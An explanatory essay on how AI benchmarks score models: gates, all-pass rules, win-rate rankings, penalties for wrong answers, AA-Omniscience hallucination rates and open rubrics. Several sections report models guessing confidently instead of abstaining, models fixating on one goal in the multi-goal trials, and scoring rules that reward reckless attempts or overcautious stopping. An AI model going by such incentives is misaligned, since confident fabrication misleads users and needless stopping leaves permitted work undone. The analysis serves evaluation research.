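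In the task with unbounded goals, both models often put everything into one of the two goals. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku divided its ten units fairly evenly for the first few steps, then switched to a single goal and finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. An explicit hint to balance the goals helped considerably, but even with the hint, GPT-4o mini finished one trial with totals of 125 and 1,105.

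Pihlakas and Kuriakose selected these trials as examples of failure, and in other trials the models succeeded to the end. The paper does not report failure rates, and both models are small ones from 2024, so the results are weak evidence of how often current models would fail. But the pattern is informative because the rewards already had diminishing returns, which favor balance. The models lost reward by behaving this way, so they were failing to follow the scoring rule rather than exploiting it. Diminishing returns can rank a one-sided model lower without making it more balanced.

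Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that training may have simply added objectives together, which often makes it good enough to concentrate on one. They also suggest that models may imitate their own recent actions. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

### Gates

Some failures make a piece of work unacceptable however good the rest is. A gate sets the score for the whole task to zero when such a failure occurs. Four of the benchmarks that Artificial Analysis runs have gates.

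| Benchmark | A task scores zero if the model | Otherwise it earns |
|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench-AA | breaks any guardrail | the share of objectives completed |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | fails any blocking check or looks up the solution | a weighted score over the rubric |
| Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 | includes any material hallucination | the share of three judges who found every criterion met |
| GDP.pdf | misses any criterion | full credit |

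In AutomationBench-AA, an objective is something the agent must make true, such as a correct entry in a customer database. A guardrail is something that is already true and must stay true. An agent that completes nine of ten objectives and breaks one guardrail scores 0, while an agent that completes three and breaks none scores 30%.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin. Maintainers of open-source projects divided the criteria for each task into blockers and non-blockers. A maintainer would refuse a change that fails a blocker, for example because the code does not work or alters unrelated files. Non-blockers, such as readability, only affect how much credit an acceptable change receives.

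Within a task, a gate prevents good work from offsetting a violation. But AutomationBench-AA averages scores across its tasks, so a high score on one task can still offset a violation in another. In the Intelligence Index, good coding results can offset it too.

A gate also takes fewer points off for a harmful mistake when the model has completed less of the task. Breaking a guardrail lowers the score by 100 points on an otherwise perfect task, but has no effect on the score if the agent has completed no objectives. A fixed deduction, such as negative points in a rubric, would count against the agent in both cases.

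#### All-pass scoring

All-pass scoring makes every criterion a gate, because a model that misses one fails the task. GDP.pdf has 1,275 criteria for its 100 tasks, an average of 12.75 per task. If a model meets each criterion with probability p, and the criteria are independent, it passes an average task with probability p^12.75. Raising p from 95% to 99% lifts the all-pass rate from 52% to 88%, although the share of criteria met rises by only four percentage points.

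Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, uses the same rule in its Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB). Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026) designed the benchmark to mirror how large law firms assign and review work. Clawdbytes (2026) quotes Harvey as saying that a report that finds eight of ten risks "is not 80% useful; it is materially incomplete", because the missing issue could change the economics of the deal. LawNext describes a task about a fictional $458 million acquisition that has 57 criteria. If the criteria were independent, a model would have to meet each one 98.8% of the time to pass such a task half the time. When Artificial Analysis first ran the benchmark, before adding the hallucination gate, the leader, Claude Fable 5, scored 14.2%.

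Criteria are rarely independent, however. In Surge AI's own results for GDP.pdf, GPT-5.5 met 76.76% of the criteria on average. If the criteria were independent, it would have met all of them on about 3% of tasks, but it did so on 25%. Its failures must therefore have clustered in particular tasks. An all-pass rate depends on this clustering as well as on the average quality of the work.

As a result, the choice of measure can decide which of two close competitors ranks first. Claude Opus 4.8 met slightly more criteria than GPT-5.5 (76.94%) but passed fewer tasks (23%). The difference of two tasks in a hundred is well within the range of chance, so it doesn't show that GPT-5.5 is more reliable.

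#### Objections to gates

One objection is that gates discard information. Three models tied at an all-pass rate of 2% in Surge AI's results, although they met 40%, 42% and 51% of the criteria. A developer whose model improves from meeting five criteria per task to meeting ten might see no change in the score. This makes an all-pass rate a poor guide to progress while models are still far from passing.

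Publishing a second number largely solves this problem. Artificial Analysis reports both the all-pass rate and the average share of criteria met on GDP.pdf, and Vals AI does the same for Harvey's benchmark. Cognition publishes both a pass rate and a score with partial credit. But other sites may copy only one number, as Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* does with the partial-credit score.

Gates also magnify grader errors. If a judge wrongly fails 1% of the criteria that an answer meets, a perfect answer loses 1% of its score on average under partial credit. Under all-pass scoring, 12% of perfect answers fail with 12.75 independent criteria, and 44% fail with 57. These errors hurt strong models most, because a weak model's answers would usually have failed anyway.

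It can also be hard to tell whether the judge made an error. Artificial Analysis' *GDP.pdf Benchmark* describes an answer by Gemini 3.5 Flash about the subtypes of a genetic disorder. The answer met ten of eleven criteria but failed because it listed a related syndrome among the subtypes. The model had introduced the answer as covering "subtypes and clinical presentations", so a more lenient judge might have passed it.

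Harvey LAB-AA scores each task by the share of its three judges that find every criterion met. This makes the result less dependent on a single judge but does not remove the bias. If each judge wrongly fails 12% of perfect answers, the average score for perfect answers is still 88%. A majority vote on each criterion would work better. If each judge independently made errors on 1% of criteria, 99.6% of perfect answers would pass a task with 12.75 criteria. The benefit would be smaller if the judges made the same mistakes, as judges built on similar models may do.

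AutomationBench-AA avoids the problem by using code to check the final state of the simulated applications. For FrontierCode, Lu and colleagues asked each task's creator to write a deliberately wrong solution that might pass and a valid but unusual solution that might fail. The unusual solution matters more for a gate because it reveals checks that are too rigid.

A gate can depend on a debatable criterion even when the grader makes no errors. One FrontierCode task asked for a helper function that prints warnings. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the helper for the first line and printed the rest directly. The output was the same, but a later change to the helper could have sent the lines to different places. Because the maintainer had made this criterion a blocker, the solution scored zero, the same score as code that does not work at all. The score is fair if the maintainer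 would have rejected the solution for this reason.

A further objection is that gates reward timid behaviour. Suppose an agent in AutomationBench-AA has completed a share c of the objectives. It could complete a further share g, but with a probability v of breaking a guardrail. If it stops, it scores c. If it continues, it scores (1 − v)(c + g) on average. Continuing is better when

v < g / (c + g)

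An agent that has completed 80% of the objectives should therefore leave the last 20% undone if the risk of a violation is above 20%. The rule treats all violations alike, so stopping there may be sensible when the violation would be serious, such as sending confidential data to the wrong customer, but overcautious when it would be trivial.

But a gate never makes complete inaction attractive, because an agent that does nothing breaks no guardrails and still scores zero. When c is zero, the formula favours any attempt with some chance of avoiding a violation, however dangerous. The rule makes agents too bold at the start of a task if violations do serious harm, and possibly too cautious near the end.

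All-pass scoring does not reward caution at any stage, because unfinished work earns nothing. If a legal memo needs a fact that the agent cannot find, the agent scores zero whether it omits the fact or guesses wrong, but a lucky guess can earn full credit. The hallucination gate in Harvey LAB-AA does not change this, because it only deters false claims that the criteria do not require. A designer would have to score some outcomes below zero to make stopping better than a reckless attempt.

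The hallucination gate may also have little effect on the leading models' scores. GPT-6.2 Astra at medium effort had the lowest rate in Artificial Analysis's figures, with 0.03 material hallucinations per task. This means at most 3% of its tasks contained one, so the gate lowered its score by at most three points.

### Ranking by win rate

Averages and minimums both need components on comparable scales. A designer can remove that need by using only the order of the models on each task. For example, HELM, a large benchmark from Stanford, ranks models by average win rate, which is the share of comparisons a model wins across all tasks and opponents. If a task is scored in dollars earned, beating a competitor by one dollar or by a million counts as one win, so a component with no maximum score can't dominate the others.

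The disadvantage is that win rates ignore the size of a lead. Models A and B from the start of this section would tie, with one win each. A model's win rate also depends on which other models take part. Suppose A beats B on three of five tasks, and then a third model, C, joins.

| Tasks | Order without C | Order with C |
|---|---|---|
| 3 tasks | A, B | A, B, C |
| 2 tasks | B, A | B, C, A |
| **Win rate of A** | 3 of 5 (60%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
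| **Win rate of B** | 2 of 5 (40%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |

B overtakes A, although the results between them have not changed and C never beats B. A developer with several models could exploit this by submitting a weak model that its main competitor sometimes loses to.

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, connect this problem to the theory of voting, with tasks as voters and models as candidates. They prove a version of Arrow's impossibility theorem, which the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. With at least three tasks and three models, no rule that uses only the order of models on each task can meet all of these conditions:

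- No single task decides the ranking alone.
- A model that beats another on every task ranks above it.
- The order of two models depends only on how the tasks order those two.
- The rule works for every possible combination of task rankings.

Average win rate breaks the third condition. The theorem does not apply to means of scores, because they use the size of each lead. If each model's scores are fixed, adding a third model cannot reverse the order of two others under an arithmetic mean, a geometric mean, a minimum or a gate. Elo ratings depend on the other models, so Artificial Analysis freezes a model's AA-Briefcase rating for the Intelligence Index when it adds the model.

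Zhang and Hardt also found that benchmarks with more varied tasks have less stable rankings, a trade-off they measured in existing benchmarks but did not prove. For seven benchmarks that average scores, they looked for the largest change in ranking they could produce by replacing some of the correct answers in each task with random ones. The replacement shrinks all the gaps between models on a task by the same proportion, so it has the same effect as lowering the task's weight.

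The more the tasks differed in how they ranked the models, the more the overall ranking could change, with a correlation of 0.96. Task rankings differed widely on the Open LLM Leaderboard, and in the worst case 54% of the pairs among its top 100 models changed order. On GLUE, an older set of similar language tasks, 11% did. In these worst cases a task could lose 99% or more of its weight. Zhang and Hardt call such a change "irrelevant", which is debatable. But even when every task kept at least half of its original answers, 13% of the pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard could change order.

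Zhang and Hardt took the top fifth of the models in each of eleven benchmarks that rank by win rate, then added weaker models chosen to change the order of that top fifth as much as possible. In more than half of the benchmarks, at least one model moved by half the possible distance or more. Many benchmarks covered only 26 models, so the top fifth was about five models and half the possible distance was two places. The correlation between variety and instability was also weaker here, at 0.61.

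The same instability appears when a benchmark combines different qualities of a model instead of different tasks. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) ranked models on accuracy, speed and output length in each of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test. In world history, Claude 3 Opus was third of 15 models by average rank, which orders models the same way as win rate. Adding Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15, moved Claude 3 Opus to fifth, behind GPT-3.5. Llama 2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so it lowered only Claude 3 Opus in the speed ranking. The paper found similar reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

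Comparing models two at a time avoids this problem. One model beats another if it is better on most of the qualities, whatever other models exist. But the results can then form a cycle, as they did in formal logic:

| Quality | Best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 (0.65) | Qwen1.5 (0.49) | GPT-3.5 (0.40) |
| Time in seconds | Qwen1.5 (0.32) | GPT-3.5 (0.41) | GPT-4 (0.49) |
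| Length in bytes | GPT-3.5 (1.00) | GPT-4 (1.17) | Qwen1.5 (2.00) |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of the three qualities, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two, so no ranking of the models can match all three results.

Arrow's theorem assumes that a rule must work for every combination of rankings, but real benchmarks may never produce the combinations that cause problems. For example, cycles cannot occur with an odd number of qualities if the models can be ordered along a line, perhaps by size, so that scores on each quality peak at one point and fall steadily on either side. Gordienko and colleagues tested many groups of three to five models. Pairwise comparisons always gave a consistent ranking with three measures of accuracy, and did so in 81% of cases with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency.

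When there is no consistent ranking, Gordienko and colleagues recommend checking whether one model beats all the others. If none does, they recommend reporting the smallest group whose members each beat every model outside it. They tried this on 80 datasets from OpenML, a repository of machine learning experiments. Forty had a consistent ranking and another 21 had a single winner. Eighteen of the remaining 19 gave a shortlist smaller than the full set of models. A buyer could choose from the shortlist based on the quality that matters most for the intended work.

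## Penalties for wrong answers

Unlike a gate, a penalty for wrong answers puts failure below abstention, so "I don't know" can become the best available answer.

On the scale of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −L for a wrong one, answering with a probability p of being right earns an average of

p − (1 − p)L

This beats the zero for abstaining when

p > L/(1 + L)

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold, t. A designer can set a particular threshold by using a penalty of L = t/(1 − t).

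| Penalty L | Threshold t | Average score at 60% confidence | Average score at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.60 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.00 | 0.50 |

Without a penalty, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, with an instruction to reply only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. A random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so even this kind of guess raises the expected score on a test with L = 0. A penalty of 1/364 would cancel that gain, but a guess with a 10% chance of being right would still raise the expected score.

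The rule predates language models. Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, studied machines that recognise patterns such as printed characters and can reject a doubtful case instead of classifying it. If the penalties are Cₑ for an error, Cᵣ for a rejection and C꜀ for a correct classification, the machine should accept its best guess when the probability that the guess is right exceeds (Cₑ − Cᵣ)/(Cₑ − C꜀). With penalties of L, 0 and −1, this threshold is L/(1 + L).

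### Negative marking in exams

Exam boards have also long penalized wrong answers to discourage guessing. Kalai and colleagues list India's JEE, NEET and GATE exams, the American AMC mathematics contests, and earlier versions of the SAT, AP and GRE as examples. In four of these, the marks for multiple-choice questions set quite a low confidence threshold for answering.

| Exam | Right / blank / wrong | L | Threshold | Chance of a blind guess |
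|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT (until 2016) | 1 / 0 / −¼ | 0.25 | 20% | 20% |
| NEET | 4 / 0 / −1 | 0.25 | 20% | 25% |
| GATE, one-mark questions | 1 / 0 / −⅓ | 0.33 | 25% | 25% |
| AMC 12 | 6 / 1.5 / 0 | 0.33 | 25% | 20% |

The AMC deducts nothing for a wrong answer but awards 1.5 points for a blank. Compared with a blank, a right answer gains 4.5 points and a wrong one loses 1.5, the same ratio as in GATE. On average, a blind guess scores the same as a blank on the old SAT and GATE, lower on the AMC, and higher on NEET, despite NEET's deduction for wrong answers.

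These penalties also made scores depend partly on willingness to take a risk. A student who could rule out one of the SAT's five options had a 25% chance of guessing right, above the threshold, but some students would still leave the question blank. *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess* (Baldiga, 2014) found in an experiment that women skipped more questions than men when wrong answers were penalised. *The Impact of Penalties for Wrong Answers on the Gender Gap in Test Scores* (Coffman and Klinowski, 2020) studied Chile's national college entry exam before and after Chile removed the penalty. The change reduced a large gender gap in skipped questions and narrowed the gap in scores, mainly among high performers.

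A penalised benchmark has the same problem, except that a developer can change a model's willingness to guess through training. Two models with identical knowledge can get very different scores.

### One hundred questions, three models

Three hypothetical models take the same 100-question test. Model A answers every question and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. Model B gets 50 right and 10 wrong and abstains on 40. Model C gets 35 right and abstains on the other 65.

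| Penalty L | Model A | Model B | Model C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 50 | 35 | A, B, C |
| 1 | 20 | 40 | 35 | B, C, A |
| 3 | −60 | 20 | 35 | C, B, A |
| 9 | −300 | −40 | 35 | C, B, A |

A and B change places at L = 1/3, where both score 46.7. A and C change places at L = 0.625, and B and C at L = 1.5. A designer can therefore put any of the three first by choosing a penalty between 0 and 2.

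All three could be the same model with different instructions about when to answer. It would always be right on 35 questions, right 60% of the time on another 25, and right 25% of the time on the last 40. A answers every question, B skips the last 40, and C also skips the middle 25. Answering the last 40 raises the expected score when the threshold is below 25% (L < 1/3), and answering the middle 25 raises it when the threshold is below 60% (L < 1.5). On this reading, the table ranks three levels of caution and contains no information about which of the three knows more.

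Large penalties also make scores noisier. On a 100-question test, the random choice of questions gives B's score a standard error of 5 points at L = 0 and about 29 points at L = 9. At L = 9, a few questions can therefore decide the ranking.

Penalties also make mistakes in the answer key matter more. If the grader wrongly rejects a share e of right answers, the confidence threshold for answering rises from t to t/(1 − e). With a penalty of L = 9, a 5% rate of wrongful rejection raises the threshold from 90% to about 95%. A 10% rate raises it to 100%, so a model gains nothing on average even from answers with 100% confidence. A benchmark with this penalty therefore needs an answer key with a wrongful rejection rate far below 10%.

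### Ten popular benchmarks

Kalai and colleagues checked how ten widely used benchmarks treat abstention. The ten were SWE-bench, Humanity's Last Exam, and benchmarks from two curated leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard.

| Benchmark | Main scoring method | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR | multiple-choice accuracy | none |
| BBH | multiple choice or exact match | none |
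| MATH (hardest level), Omni-MATH | match with a reference answer | none |
| Humanity's Last Exam | multiple choice or match with a reference answer | none |
| IFEval | programs check whether the reply follows instructions | none |
| SWE-bench | the code change passes the tests | none |
| WildBench | a language model grades the reply from 1 to 10 | partial |

Even WildBench, the exception, may favor guessing. Its rubric gives 3 or 4 points to a reply that does not meaningfully help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations. "I don't know" could therefore score below a fabricated answer. When language models do the grading, guessing has a further advantage because the grader sometimes accepts a wrong answer.

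The survey covers the most visible benchmarks of mid-2025 rather than a random sample, but the pattern still holds in the current Intelligence Index. Of its nine tests, only AA-Omniscience scores abstaining higher than answering wrongly.

Kalai and colleagues conclude that adding a few tests of hallucination, meaning plausible but false statements, will not be enough while the main benchmarks reward guessing. For example, suppose a leaderboard averages ten tests with similar questions, nine with no penalty and one with L = 1. If a model follows the same policy on all of them, a wrong answer loses 0.1 points on average, so answering raises the model's expected score whenever its chance of being right is above about 9%. The one test with a penalty would need L = 10 to raise that threshold to 50%. Kalai and colleagues argue from the scoring rules that this incentive keeps models hallucinating,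 but they did not train models under different penalties to measure the effect.

Their remedy is to put penalties into the mainstream tests themselves, SWE-bench included, and to tell the model what the penalty is. (The preprint gives penalties of 1, 2 and 9 for thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%. The 2 is a misprint, since its own formula gives 3; a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of 67%.)

The launch announcement for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) agrees that unpenalised grading encourages models to attempt everything, but distinguishes factual questions from other work. It holds that a model should never make up facts, while an attempt that might fail can be useful in tasks such as coding a new feature. How much harm a failed attempt does depends on whether someone catches the error. If a developer runs the tests and discards a failed code change, the attempt does little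 harm. But a faulty change that nobody notices can be worse than no change, and a benchmark that scores both as zero does not measure this difference.

### AA-Omniscience

The first version of AA-Omniscience (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or removed ambiguous ones. For example, it narrowed a question about a contract law case by specifying the court and the year of the decision.

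Models answer without search or other tools. The instructions tell them that they should answer only if they are confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong. For example, the reference answer for the heating value of coal coke is 24.8, so "25" counts as partially correct and "28.0" as incorrect.

The main score, which Artificial Analysis first called the Omniscience Index and now calls the net score, is

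100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

The score runs from −100 for a model that answers everything wrongly to 100 for one that answers everything correctly. Jackson and colleagues took the idea of a penalised average from Wei and colleagues (2024), who created SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark of short factual questions, and set the penalty, L, to 1. Partial answers score zero, like abstentions, so an answer that might be partly right can be worth giving even if it is less than 50% likely to be fully right. For example, an answer with a 40% chance of being right, a 25% chance of being partly right and a 35% chance of being wrong earns 0.05 on average.

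At launch, only three of the 36 models scored above zero.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, share of all questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | just above 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | about −6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | about −10 |

The share of wrong answers is the hallucination rate multiplied by the share of questions the model did not get right, and the last two net scores are calculated from it. Claude 4.5 Haiku gave fewer than half as many correct answers as GPT-5 but still scored higher because it guessed less.

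Despite its name, the hallucination rate differs from the share of a model's answers that are wrong. GPT-5's hallucination rate was 81%, but about 56% of its answers were wrong, leaving out partial answers. For Claude 4.5 Haiku, which had a much lower hallucination rate, the share was about 58%. Answers from the two models were therefore about equally likely to be wrong, but Claude 4.5 Haiku gave far fewer of them.

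A model that abstained on every question would have scored zero and ranked fourth. This is because at L = 1, a model with more wrong answers than right ones scores below zero, and most models got more of these questions wrong than right. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but add that no real model came close to abstaining on everything, since the most cautious one attempted 42% of the questions.

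Jackson and colleagues also deliberately kept the questions unusually hard, using results from models from many laboratories. This selection can make a model look more overconfident than it is in ordinary use. If a model is right on 70% of the questions it answers with 70% confidence, and a filter removes many of the correctly answered ones, its success rate on the rest will be below 70%. The hallucination rates are therefore better for comparing models on this test than for predicting how often a model will mislead someone who asks everyday questions.

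A model that knows enough can also lead a ranking intended to discourage wrong answers, even if it guesses often. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Google's model took first place soon after the launch with a net score of 13, thanks to accuracy 14 points above Grok 4's. Its hallucination rate was 88%, according to *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning*, so when it did not get a question right, it nearly always gave a wrong answer.

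Version 1.1, from October 2026, has half as many questions. Artificial Analysis removed those that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, and added new ones. These changes lowered most models' scores, but the best results are still far higher than a year ago. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Claude Fable 5.2 first, with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. A new set of public questions gives almost the same net scores as the private ones, with a correlation of 0.991 across 86 models and an average difference of 0.2 points, so there was no sign at launch that developers had gained by training on the public questions.

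### Thresholds that move

A wrong answer lowers the net score by the same amount for every model. Other metrics divide by a quantity that depends on the model's own answers, so their thresholds vary from model to model. The three hypothetical models show how much results can differ between such metrics.

| Metric | Model A | Model B | Model C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 50% | 35% | A |
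| Net score (L = 1) | 20 | 40 | 35 | B |
| F-score | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.52 | B |
| Share of attempted questions answered correctly | 60% | 83% | 100% | C |
| Hallucination rate | 100% | 20% | 0% | C |
| Intelligence Index points, out of 15 | 6.0 | 9.0 | 8.5 | B |

SimpleQA's F-score is the harmonic mean of two shares: right answers among all questions, and right answers among attempted questions. If a model attempts n of N questions and gets c right, this works out as

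F = 2c / (N + n)

Attempting one more question adds 1 to the denominator and, on average, 2p to the numerator. The fraction rises when 2p is greater than F, so answering pays when

p > F/2

A model with an F-score of 0.4 should answer whenever it is more than 20% sure, and a model with an F-score of 0.8 whenever it is more than 40% sure. These thresholds correspond to penalties of 0.25 and 0.67. The weaker model thus has more incentive to guess, although its wrong answers mislead users just as much. The threshold never exceeds 50%, so the F-score cannot represent uses where a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good.

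The hallucination rate alone has the opposite fault. A wrong answer raises it, and answering correctly instead of abstaining never lowers it, so abstaining is always the safest choice. On Artificial Analysis's current leaderboard, the small model LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate, at 8%, behind two configurations of Gemini 4.

The Intelligence Index combines this rate with accuracy. Let u be the share of questions a model does not answer correctly and h its hallucination rate. The test then contributes

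10(1 − u) + 5(1 − h)

index points. Suppose the model replaces one abstention, out of N questions, with an answer.

- **If the answer is right,** accuracy adds 10/N points. But the hallucination rate now has one question fewer in its denominator, uN, so it rises by about h/(uN), which costs 5h/(uN) points.
- **If the answer is wrong,** the hallucination rate rises by 1/(uN), which costs 5/(uN) points.

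Multiplying everything by uN/5 turns the net gain from a right answer into 2u − h and the loss from a wrong one into 1. Answering therefore pays when p(2u − h) is greater than 1 − p, or

p > 1 / (1 + 2u − h)

The equivalent penalty is L = 1/(2u − h). The lower weights in June had the same two-to-one ratio and gave the same threshold.

| Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Threshold | Equivalent L |
|---|---|---|---|
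| 0% (always abstains) | 0% | 33% | 0.5 |
| 50% | 4% | 51% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 40% | 63% | 1.7 |
| 50% | 59% | 71% | 2.4 |
| 79% | 4% | 72% | 2.6 |
| 79% | 57% | above 100% | none |

The last row describes Claude Fable 5.2. Its accuracy of 79% and net score of 67 imply that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, which is 57% of the 21% it did not get right. For this model, replacing an abstention with an answer that is certain to be right still lowers the index score. If it correctly answered 100 of the questions on which it now abstains or answers partially, its accuracy would rise by 3.3 points, but its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 68%, and it would lose 0.2 index points. It could gain about 0.06 points by abstaining on roughly 100 questions that it now answers correctly.

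These amounts are small, and Claude Fable 5.2 would gain much more by abstaining on half of the questions it now gets wrong, which would add 1.4 index points. But a score that falls when a model correctly answers more questions has a design flaw that the net score lacks.

### What a low hallucination rate is worth

Hallucination rates still differ widely among leading models. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's rate on the old question set fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, without a loss of accuracy. On version 1.1, Artificial Analysis measured 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol in November, both at maximum effort. Gemini 4 Argon has a rate of 4%, and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) lists fewer hallucinations as one of the two main reasons for the model's gains in the index.

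If GPT-6.2 Astra cut its rate from 59% to 4% at the same accuracy, it would gain 0.05 × 55 = 2.75 index points. That is a small gain for such a large change in behavior, and an improvement of 18 percentage points on FrontierCode would add the same amount. It would still close most of the three-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and the leader.

Abstaining more often usually also means fewer right answers, which can lower the net score even when the index stays the same or rises. Consider a hypothetical model whose accuracy falls from 70% to 42.5% as its hallucination rate falls from 59% to 4%. Its index points would stay at 9.05, because the lower hallucination rate would offset the loss of right answers to more than a quarter of the questions. Its net score, which is the benchmark's own main score, would drop from 52 to 40.

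## Stating the penalty and asking for a probability

If a benchmark doesn't state the penalty for a wrong answer, a model can't adjust its caution to match, so the scores favor models that happen to have the right amount of caution for that penalty. A designer can avoid this by stating the penalty in the question, or by asking for a probability with each answer and scoring that probability.

### The argument for open rubrics

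The *Nature* article *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) proposes stating the penalty. It calls a question that comes with its scoring rule an open rubric. The article develops the group's 2025 preprint.

Kalai and colleagues argue that a benchmark's designer should state the penalty for a wrong answer, so that the model doesn't have to guess how serious an error is. They start from the premise that developers choose data, training methods and finished models partly by their scores, so models come to do what the scores reward. Scoring by accuracy rewards guessing. A penalty would correct this, but the right size depends on the question. Inventing a meaning for an acronym usually does less harm than inventing the load limit of an elevator. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a right answer above no answer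 and no answer above a wrong one, but they don't specify by how much. If a benchmark applies the same hidden penalty to every question, a model that is sensibly more careful about elevators can lose points for it.

For L = 1, the added text could state that a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. In their main experiment, Kalai and colleagues instead offered a reward for abstaining, which they consider easier to understand. At a threshold of 75%, a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0.75 and a wrong answer 0. Subtracting 0.75 from each and dividing by 0.25 gives 1, 0 and −3, so this is equivalent to a penalty of L = 3.

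Telling models that there is no penalty can also change their ranking. Kalai and colleagues gave two OpenAI models SimpleQA's 4,326 factual questions, with and without an instruction to make a best guess.

| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | none | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | none | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | always guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
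| o4-mini | always guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

Without the instruction, o4-mini is 4.6 points more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but GPT-5-mini leads by 1.6 points when the instruction is added. The original gap arose because o4-mini guessed more often, which accuracy alone did not show.

### An experiment with four models

Kalai and colleagues then asked whether a benchmark's scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a method that reduces hallucinations. They chose a simple consistency check, in which the model answers a question twice, independently, and judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer. Otherwise it abstains.

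They tried the check on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each cell shows the average score per question, first without the check and then with it.

| Model | L = 0, not stated | L = 1, not stated | L = 0, stated | L = 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
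| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

When no rule is stated, a model's score at L = 0 minus its score at L = 1 is its share of wrong answers. For Gemini 3 Pro, the check cut wrong answers from 28% to 9% of questions and right answers from 71% to 61%. Accuracy reflects only the drop in right answers, so a developer who wanted a high accuracy score would leave the check out. When a rule was stated, the check raised every model's score at every penalty tested.

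However, the check also raised scores for all four models under a hidden penalty of L = 1. Stating the rule reversed the check's effect on scores only at L = 0, and there Kalai and colleagues used a different check. Because the instructions told the model never to abstain, it picked the better of its two answers, which raised accuracy by one or two points. The experiment therefore shows that a system that adapts its caution to the rule isn't penalized under open rubrics, but not that training on open rubrics would reduce hallucinations.

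Stating the rule improved some scores even without the check. At L = 1, Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. At L = 0, Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 0.37 to 0.46, which narrowed its gap to GPT-5 from 12 points to 4.

The models did much worse at higher penalties. At L = 3 and L = 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. A negative score at L = 3 means fewer than 75% of a model's answers were right, although the instructions made answering worthwhile only above that level. The models generally abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough.

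### Do models follow a stated penalty?

In ordinary use, people rarely tell a model how much harm an error would do, as Kalai and colleagues concede. They also accept that a test with hidden penalties suited to each context could measure whether a model recognises on its own when an error would be serious. The designers of such a test would have to assess the harms, which is hard. Kalai and colleagues defend open rubrics by comparing models to students, who guess more in exams than in everyday life because they know the difference. They argue that accuracy benchmarks leave models "always in exam mode".

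This defence assumes that a model can learn to guess when told to and still be careful when nobody mentions a rule. GPT-5-mini behaved roughly this way on SimpleQA, but one model is weak evidence. The objection applies less to companies that build products on a model, since they can state a penalty in the system prompt even if their customers never mention one.

Open rubrics may also test how well a model follows instructions more than how well it recognises the limits of its knowledge. To score well, a model needs some knowledge of the subject, a good estimate of its chance of being right, and the ability to compare that estimate with the threshold. Several independent studies suggest that models often fail at the comparison.

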